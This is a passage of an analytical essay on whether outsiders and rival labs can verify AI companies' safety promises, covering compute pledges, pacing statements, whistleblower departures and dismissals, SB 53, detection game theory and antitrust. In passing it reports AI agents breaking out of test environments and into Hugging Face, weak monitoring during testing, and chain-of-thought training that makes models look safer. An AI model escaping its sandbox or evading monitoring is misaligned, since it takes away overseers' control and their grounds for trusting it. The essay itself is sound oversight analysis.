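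Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, and Mowshowitz quotes the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The endorsement supported developing tools for slowing down but did not commit Anthropic to using them. A few signatories wanted more. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

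Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He committed Anthropic only to the first of three steps, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He did not announce that the company was slowing down. For the other two steps, he asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes that difficult, and he asked democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

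Amodei's November essay follows the same pattern. It proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily and hopes to formalise this over time. The closest he comes to promising not to pursue a line of research is a remark in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it is possible to build AI safely, "we would stop", but nobody outside the company could tell when its leaders had stopped believing this.

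*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) objects that the industry should not police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. The objection is only partly fair, since Amodei asks governments to impose rules on all companies, including his own. But his request places very little burden on Anthropic until a government grants it.

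OpenAI has made similar requests. In September it said it would advocate for international approaches to determining "when and how development should slow or stop". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", though he did not say when OpenAI's next one would be.

If a company did promise to go more slowly, outsiders would also need to know how fast it would otherwise have gone. Suppose a company planned to release a model in March and released it in June. It may have spent the three months on safety, or its engineers may have been late. Even full access to the company's records might not show whether it slowed down on purpose, because the March plan could have been unrealistic from the start.

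A limit at a fixed level avoids this problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Whether a company has trained a model past a given score does not depend on what it planned to do. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the check, and only the company can measure a model it has not released.

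### Whether products give forbidden research away

Testing an AI company's products may not show whether it has kept a promise not to pursue a line of research. Companies spend billions of dollars on research and have to earn the money back, so they have a reason to turn their discoveries into products that outsiders can test. But this doesn't guarantee that every discovery will reach a product, or that tests will reveal the research behind it.

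Outsiders can check some of these promises by looking at the products a company releases. If a company promised never to build a system that clones people's voices and then sold one, its customers would quickly notice. This method works only if the forbidden research produces a distinctive ability, the company offers that ability to many people, and it could not have obtained the ability without breaking the promise. Outsiders can also check a promise not to launch a model far ahead of rival models, provided that the company put the promise in writing.

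Most of the promises above don't meet these conditions. A model might write better code because its developer ran forbidden experiments in automated research, or because the developer used better data and more chips. Outsiders couldn't tell from the model's answers whether its developer had trained it for six days in late September or paused. Baker and colleagues' experiment also suggests that training on the chain of thought can make a product look safer.

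Internal deployment weakens the argument further, because a company can profit from a model without selling it. The Next Web reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its main codebase, and that the typical respondent in an internal poll of 130 research staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic then offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also lets its employees use a model before the public can, and has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a dangerous model protects the public but lengthens the period when only the company knows what the model can do.

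A year without any sign of a breach is weaker evidence that a company kept its promise if the results of a breach are unlikely to reach a product. Suppose that when a company breaks a promise not to pursue a line of research, there is a 50% chance that the results reach a product within a year, and that outsiders would recognise them half the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the company will keep its promise should be 57% confident that it did after a year with no sign of a breach. If the company mostly uses the results internally, so that the chance of their reaching a product falls to 10%, the observer should be only 51% confident.

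The results of forbidden research may eventually reach the public in a form that outsiders cannot trace. A company could use a forbidden model to write training code and choose experiments for its successor, then delete the forbidden model and release only the successor. Customers could test the successor as much as they liked, but they would need the company's records to learn how the company made it.

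## How broken promises have come to light

Most of what outsiders know about broken promises comes from people who worked at the companies. They can lose their jobs or shares for speaking up, so many who know about a breach say nothing. A breach can become public in at least five ways.

| Route | Who must act | What it costs them | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public departure | An employee who resigns | A salary, and perhaps shares | That an insider was unhappy, and sometimes why | People also leave for money or over unrelated quarrels |
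| Anonymous source | An employee and a reporter | The employee's job, if the company finds out | Private decisions, sometimes while they still matter | Readers cannot judge the source's motives |
| Leaked document | Someone with access to it | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Exact wording, dates and signatures | The leaker chooses what to release |
| Lawsuit | A plaintiff with a legal claim, and a judge | Years of work and large fees | Internal messages and sworn testimony | Each side picks the evidence that helps it, and much stays sealed |
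| Official inquiry | A legislator or regulator | Staff time and political capital | Answers on the record, and documents if the inquiry can compel them | The company can answer a narrower question than the one it got |

Outsiders notice staff departures most easily but often learn the least from them. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of New York's city council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, then asked Coxon to appear at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His warning was about the technology in general, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Anthropic has broken any particular promise.

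Lawsuits can uncover things that nobody would leak, but they are slow. In autumn 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He described it under oath two years later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk could sue partly because he had helped to found OpenAI and given it money, so someone who had only read the Superalignment announcement probably could not have sued.

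### How long the compute shortfall stayed hidden

OpenAI made its 20% pledge on 5 July 2023. Ten and a half months later, on 21 May 2024, Fortune published Kahn's report that the Superalignment team had received far less. The New Yorker published the first figure for what the team received in 2026, nearly three years after the pledge and about two years after OpenAI closed the team.

Ten months was probably quick for a breach of this kind to come to light. The team had about 25 members when it closed, and many of them could see that managers were refusing its requests. Both of its leaders had just resigned, and Leike had complained in public four days before Kahn's article appeared. Even so, Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. If the team had carried on with too little compute and its leaders had stayed, outsiders might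 have waited much longer to learn of the breach.

The team's share of OpenAI's compute probably took longer to come to light because fewer people knew it. Researchers would remember having a request refused, but calculating the share requires records from the whole company.

### Reviews that staff said were skipped or rushed

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The test became public in June 2024, when Kokotajlo described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed it. The approval requirement was an internal rule rather than a public promise, but the case shows that a company's denial can be unreliable.

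OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Only two months later, the Washington Post reported staff complaints that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It's unclear whether OpenAI broke its White House promise to test models before release, because it did test GPT-4o, even if it rushed.

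The early 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging systems became public partly through Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, which retells a podcast interview from June 2024, human resources then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning for sharing it. The New York Times reported the intrusion a month after the podcast. OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to the dismissal, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined. A dismissed employee has reason to make the company look bad, but the newspaper's report confirmed that an incident had occurred.

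Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent Altman on 29 October, and the letter cites the New York Times.

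The group's leader, Representative Greg Casar, had already written to OpenAI that summer. The company answered on 31 August without mentioning the employees' warnings. The lawmakers could object to the omission only because somebody had told a newspaper about the warnings. Their October letter contained 11 sets of questions, but as members of the minority party they could not force OpenAI to answer.

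Press reports can mislead. When OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team, TNW added a note to its story admitting that it had not asked the company for comment before publishing. Several articles may also rest on one witness. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal complaints, press reports, open letters and social media posts. Nolan (2025) notes in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of it was already public. Kahn and Nolan both quote Leike's remark about "shiny products", so counting articles instead of witnesses would count it twice.

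### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to keep quiet. The company required them to sign a separation agreement that banned them from criticising it, and told them they would lose their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) if they refused. If they signed and then broke the ban, OpenAI could take the equity back.

The agreement also forbade former employees to acknowledge the ban on criticism. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was content or bound by contract. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

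Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever's departure became public. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", according to Kahn. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was already changing its paperwork, and that worried former employees could come to him. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but they made his explanation harder to accept.

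The clause could have had an effect even though OpenAI never used it, because the company never needs to take anything back if everyone who signs stays quiet.

OpenAI told former employees that month that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. It was less clear about whether it could still exclude critics from the share sales it organised, which would put pressure on them because shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way. In July the senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any provision that would allow this. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but did not make clear whether it could exclude critics from sales.

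On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

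Their main legal argument, in the text VentureBeat reprinted, was that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The same gap applies to voluntary promises, because a company can often break one without breaking any law.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discusses critics' complaint that the signatories gave few details of what they had seen. The complaint is fair, because readers could not judge how serious the concerns were. But the signatories objected partly to confidentiality agreements. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

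### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

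OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

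The day before, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They also deny leaking a story about a new model design that is harder to monitor to the news site The Information, and point out that the story damaged their own work.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The researchers said that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such contacts during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

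The other two described different circumstances. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

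Later reports added an allegation that the researchers' letter does not address. According to Constantin, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

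Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Many people who worry about security use them routinely, but a company looking for a leak has reason to find them suspicious. The missing messages might have cleared the researchers or shown that they broke the rules.

The two sides may disagree less about METR than it seems. OpenAI could have approved of Korbak talking to METR and still objected to something he shared or how he sent it. To settle this, an outsider would need to see the rules that applied at the time and the messages. OpenAI has published neither, so both its claim that the policies were "clear" and the researchers' claim that they were not are hard to check.

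The researchers also say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. So far this is the impression of three former employees with a grievance. But it is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because an employee who doesn't know which message got a colleague fired can stay safe by not messaging outsiders.

Staff may also have been afraid to speak before the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues describe a culture in which, until then, staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts. But in August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI may have become more open after that, or Kokotajlo and the three researchers may have had different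 experiences.

### Which disclosures the law protects

The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Outsiders would find that promise hard to check too, because a company can usually give another reason for firing a whistleblower. A law against such retaliation at least lets the employee challenge the firing in court.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal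 channel for such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Whether SB 53 protects someone who reports a broken promise depends mostly on where the company made the promise. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, so breaking a promise in the framework can violate the law. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so an employee who reports that the company ignores its published controls has a good claim to protection.

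Suppose a company promises a team 20% of its compute in a blog post but not in its framework, and a safety researcher finds that the team is getting 2%. The researcher would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the shortfall creates a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult when the missing research was about models that don't exist yet. The researcher might instead argue that the company made a false statement of a kind that SB 53 forbids, but the shortfall alone would not prove that.

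The law also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who allocates chips may know better than anyone how much computing a team gets, but might not qualify. Protected reports can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. SB 53 would therefore probably not have protected Korbak's messages to METR, whatever they contained.

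Other laws leave similar gaps. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any job, but only when they report a suspected violation of a law or regulation. Since August 2026, whistleblower protection in the European Union has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, but not reports of broken promises that go beyond the act.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, including badly guarded weights, whether or not the company had promised to guard them. It would also protect those who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. It would still not protect an employee who reported a broken compute pledge unless they could connect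 the shortfall to such a danger.

### What a silent year proves

The reasoning about unreported thefts applies to other promises too. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a company is keeping a promise and that it is breaking it. If the company is breaking it, there is a 30% chance that a report will surface within a year. If the company is keeping it, there is still a 2% chance of a false report. A silent year then has a probability of 98% if the company is keeping its promise and 70% if it is not, so the observer's confidence that it is keeping the promise should rise from 50% to

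0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) ≈ 58%.

If a breach had a 90% chance of surfacing, a year with no reported breach would raise the observer's confidence to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.10), or about 91%.

With the 30% chance, an observer who hears a report should be 94% confident that the company broke its promise. The observer's confidence should fall to 75% if false reports are five times as common, at 10% a year.

A breach is much more likely to surface if many people know about it. If 25 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking out in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If only three know, it is about 6%, and a silent year raises an observer's confidence that the promise was kept only to 51%. Dozens of people may notice that a safety team lacks chips, while only a handful of security staff may know about a stolen copy of the weights. Silence is therefore better evidence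 that a company kept a promise about compute than one about weight security. In practice people don't decide independently, since one resignation can encourage others to speak, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in May 2024.

When employees are afraid to report broken promises, the absence of reports is weaker evidence that a company is keeping its word. If dismissals like those at OpenAI cut the chance that a broken promise is reported within a year from 30% to 15%, a year without reports would raise an outsider's confidence in the company only from 50% to 54%. The company would look no worse, because outsiders would hear about fewer broken promises.

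Several silent years raise the observer's confidence less than they would if each year were an independent chance for a breach to surface, because the reason for the silence may last. If that chance were 30% each year, three silent years would raise confidence to 73%. But suppose the observer doesn't know whether staff are fairly free to talk, with a 50% chance each year that a breach surfaces, or frightened, with a 10% chance. If both are equally likely, the first silent year still raises confidence to 58%, but three years raise it only to 69%, because continued silence also suggests that the staff are frightened.

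### Companies whose staff talk

Companies whose staff talk more look worse than equally unreliable companies whose staff keep quiet. Suppose two companies each make 50 promises and break ten. If six of the breaches become public at the first company and only one at the second, outsiders may conclude that the first is six times as unreliable.

OpenAI's reputation probably depends partly on how much outsiders have learned about it. Most of the well-documented cases concern OpenAI, but it has also had a public fight over its chief executive, a lawsuit from a co-founder, and many former safety researchers willing to talk to reporters. Eleven of the thirteen people who signed the "right to warn" letter were current or former OpenAI employees. That could mean OpenAI treated safety worse than its rivals did, or that it had hired more people who cared enough about safety to complain. Outsiders know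 much less about xAI, where so few people work on safety that hardly anyone could notice a broken safety promise.

The bias affects comparisons between companies more than it affects the evidence for a particular breach. Silence at Google DeepMind doesn't make Kahn's sources less credible, but it isn't proof that Google DeepMind treats its safety researchers better.

Contracts can cause part of the difference. In July 2024, after a critic raised the matter online, Anthropic confirmed that some of its past severance agreements had also banned criticism of the company. It said it would not enforce the ban against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Nobody reported that Anthropic had threatened former staff's vested equity, as OpenAI had, but until then outsiders had no way of knowing about the ban. AI companies could remove doubt about such bans by publishing their standard exit agreements,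 which would reveal nothing useful to a thief or a rival.

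## Whether rivals can rely on a promise they cannot check

A company that relies on a rival's promise takes a bigger risk than a member of the public who believes it. If Google holds back a model because OpenAI has promised to do the same, and OpenAI secretly carries on, Google may lose customers and staff for nothing. A sceptic could argue that such promises are useless between rivals:

1. Restraint is costly.
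2. Each company would accept the cost only if its rivals did too.
3. No company can see whether its rivals comply.
4. Each company therefore expects the others to cheat, cheats too, and does what it would have done without the promise.

In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues called the race to the bottom on safety a "collective action problem", in which all developers would do better if everyone cooperated but each believes it gains by defecting (recounted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July 2026, Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of this problem in game theory.

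### Testing the premises

Some promises slow a company much more than others. If a company raises the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety from 6% to 12%, and capability research slows in proportion, it loses a little over three weeks of progress a year. The Future of Life Institute requested a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter, but no company paused in response. A pause that long would lose a company about eight times as much progress, and could use up the whole lead of American models over foreign ones. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, that put that lead at four to six months.

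The claim that companies will make sacrifices only together is partly right. The employees who signed July's statement on pacing AI wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. OpenAI's chief scientist went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because the company believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier" (Pachocki, 2026). He added that he did not mean to call greatly accelerating such research "the right collective action".

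But companies do make some sacrifices alone. OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, although it had its own reasons, since its agents had just broken out of their test environments. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any rival did. A more accurate premise would be that companies make small sacrifices alone but large ones only if their rivals do too.

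A company can also easily offer restraint on a condition that nobody can meet. Felstead quotes an essay in which Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". No system for verifying this exists, so the offer has not required Anthropic to slow down so far. OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to keep competing could deny that the rival was close enough to AGI or safety-conscious enough.

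A company that was serious about an offer of restraint would want others to be able to check it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If Bores is right, rivals have some reason to discount OpenAI's calls for restraint, though OpenAI may have objected only to particular drafts.

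Rival companies know more about each other than the public does. They interview and hire each other's staff, and their researchers can estimate from a released model roughly how much compute went into it. Google and Amazon, which develop their own models, also rent computing power to Anthropic, though their contracts presumably stop their AI teams from using what the companies learn this way. None of this would reveal stolen weights or a small forbidden experiment. But a promise can hold even when rivals are far from certain to catch cheating, if the companies expect to deal with each other for a long time.

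### How much detection a promise needs

Suppose two companies promise each other restraint and decide every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of *R* = 3 that year. If both cheat, each gets *P* = 1. If only one cheats, it gets *T* = 5 and the other gets less than 1. If the companies made this choice only once, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did, so neither could rely on the other's promise.

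Suppose the companies make this choice every year, with no fixed end. If one cheats, its rival finds out that year with probability *q*. If the rival finds out, cooperation ends for good, and both companies get 1 every year starting the next year. Each company values a payoff next year at *δ* times the same payoff this year, so if *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today.

A company that always complies gets *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). If it cheats once, and goes back to complying unless its rival finds out, it gets

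*T* + *δ*[*qP* + (1 − *q*)*R*]/(1 − *δ*).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) and collecting terms gives *δq*(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*), or

*q* ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*) / (*δ*(*R* − *P*)).

The threshold is the same for a company that plans to cheat every year until its rival finds out.

With these payoffs, deterring cheating requires a detection probability of about 0.11 if *δ* is 0.9 and about 0.67 if *δ* is 0.6. Cheating brings a single gain of 2 in both cases. Getting caught reduces the payoff by 2 in every later year, a loss with a present value of 18 if *δ* is 0.9 but only 3 if *δ* is 0.6. If *δ* is below 0.5, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

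A company's *δ* depends on its patience and on whether it expects the race to still be open next year. If it expects the race to be decided before the loss of a rival's cooperation would matter, it has little reason to fear that loss. Suppose a company discounts next year's payoff by 5% out of impatience alone. If it also sees a 5% chance that somebody wins the race for good this year, its *δ* is about 0.9. If it puts that chance at 37%, its *δ* is about 0.6.

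Promises between AI companies are harder to rely on because some of their leaders expect the next few years to be decisive. Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within that time. If a company thinks the first to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently, it has the strongest reason to break its promises just before that research is automated, when restraint would matter most.

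The earlier illustration assumed a 30% chance each year that a breach would surface. That would be enough if *δ* were at least 0.77. The company in the example would have a *δ* that high if it thought the chance of the race ending each year was no more than about 19%.

False alarms make promises harder to sustain. A rival might release a surprisingly good model because it had better data, and others might conclude that it had run forbidden experiments. The risk of such mistakes makes cooperation less likely to last, so a company has less to lose by cheating. If a false alarm occurs with probability *f* in a year when both companies comply, the required detection probability with these payoffs rises by 2*f*. With a *δ* of 0.9 and a 5% annual chance of a false alarm, the required probability nearly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.21. Even if both companies always complied, there would be a 40% chance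 that a false alarm would end their cooperation within ten years.

Companies could respond to an alarm more mildly, for instance by suspending cooperation for three years instead of ending it. An honest company could then recover from a mistake, but the penalty for cheating would be smaller. With a *δ* of 0.9 and no false alarms, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 0.11 to 0.41. Investigating the alarm first would be better, but that requires an investigator whom both companies will let in.

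Competitors outside the agreement also weaken it. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Suppose competition from outsiders reduces the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2 for each of two companies. The required detection probability then triples to 0.33 if *δ* is 0.9, and even certain detection is not enough if *δ* is 0.6. Adding companies to the agreement also makes full compliance less likely. If five companies each independently have a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is only 59%.

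Fear of a catastrophe should make companies more willing to comply. If an unrestrained race is worth −3 to each company instead of 1, the required detection probability falls to about 0.04 for a *δ* of 0.9 and 0.22 for a *δ* of 0.6. But Felstead points out that each company may think it is more careful than its competitors. It may then expect the danger to come from their work and see little risk in its own cheating.

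These payoffs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the model shows that the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow from poor visibility alone. It follows if the companies are also impatient, prone to false alarms or racing against others that never promised anything.

### When visible safety work crowds out the rest

Rivals might settle for promises about the safety work they can see. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why this can backfire. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If time spent on one task leaves less for another, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may do better to pay a flat wage if the worker will do some of every task without a bonus.

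Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week and splits them evenly between published evaluations, which rivals can read, and a search for flaws in the company's own monitoring, which they can't. Both are necessary, so let safety be the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives 50. If rivals and customers reward publications, the company may move to 80 hours of evaluations and 20 of searching. Rivals would then see 60% more safety work, even though safety would have fallen by a fifth, to 40.

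An agreement between companies can also shift their race toward dangerous research that is harder for rivals to see. If the agreement limits only large training runs, which are relatively easy to see because they need so many chips, researchers may put more effort into small experiments that automate AI research, even while every company complies.

How serious this is depends on whether the tasks compete. A log of who opened the model weights gives an auditor evidence and also helps the security team stop a thief. A company might also hire more people to do the visible work, without taking staff away from its other safety work. The danger is greatest when the number of safety researchers is fixed and their managers judge them by what outsiders can see.

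### Reasons to keep a promise anyway

Employees, as well as rivals, can make a company keep its word. They can see much of what it does, and some care about its promises more than its competitors do. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported his warning about losing control of AI. According to Axios, Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. He said this while still employed there, which suggests senior staff have some freedom to criticise the company. However, he did not accuse it of breaking a particular promise.

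Pressure from staff mainly helps hold companies to promises of safety resources, since far more people notice a shortage of compute than a failure of weight security. It may also help hold them to a promise not to do certain research, if that research needs a large team.

Reputation follows a similar pattern. A safety researcher with several job offers can ask future colleagues whether they get the compute they request, so a company that gives its safety teams too little may find it harder to recruit. Business customers care more about security, since an intruder who reaches the weights might also reach their data, but they can punish only the failures they hear about. Neither group gives a company much reason to hold back its research, and many customers would prefer a more capable model.

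Some promises are easy to keep because the company would want to do the same thing anyway. The clearest case is basic weight security, since a thief could sell a copy of the weights or use them to build a rival product. Suppose a company can spend $50 million a year to cut its yearly risk of theft from 10% to 2%, and a theft would cost it $1 billion. The spending saves $80 million a year on average, so rivals can rely on it without any promise. Cutting the risk further, from 2% to 0.5%, might cost another $200 million and save the company only $15 million. If a theft would also do $30 billion of harm to other people, the extra security is worth $450 million to them, but the company has no selfish reason to pay for it. It is therefore much harder to rely on a promise to protect weights from the most capable states than on a promise to protect them from ordinary criminals.

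Stating a standard can help even if nobody can yet enforce it. An employee who sees a suspicious experiment needs to know whether the company has forbidden it, and a rival that wants to reciprocate needs to know what to copy. This matters most for promises to abstain from certain research, where people disagree about what counts as a breach. It can also help with resources, if the company specifies the share, the total and the date, and with weight security, if the company names the attackers it means to stop. A precise standard should also reduce false alarms, because fewer innocent acts will look like cheating, but it won't reveal a breach that only the company's managers know about.

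### Why companies cannot simply open their books

Rivals could remove much of the doubt by showing each other their compute logs, hiring plans and research agendas. They have commercial reasons not to, since a list of experiments would give away a company's best ideas. The exchange could also speed up the race if a company learned that a rival was about to start a huge training run and hurried to start its own.

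Antitrust law is another obstacle, because sharing plans can weaken competition between rivals. A rival's compute plans can help a company predict how much the rival will be able to sell, and so what prices it can charge. Shared hiring plans can help employers hold down pay. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said he did not want AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

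Agreeing to slow down is legally riskier than exchanging test results. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, but if an agreement is to limit output, they normally condemn it without considering any justification. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause as a limit on output.

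Even if a court weighs benefits and harms, it may not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages.

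The features that would let rivals rely on a pause also make it legally risky. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk, but its rivals have no assurance that the pause will last. If the companies sign a commitment, notify each other of failed safety tests and punish anyone who cheats, their promises become more credible, but a plaintiff also gets written proof of an agreement.

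Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google without waiting for a signed agreement. They filed on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed. They alleged an illegal deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Public posts with no terms or limits seem weak evidence of a deal, but any company lawyer who reads the complaint will probably advise saying less to competitors.

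Company leaders disagree about whether they need the law to change. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. They may have had different conversations in mind, since comparing methods for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing how fast to build them.

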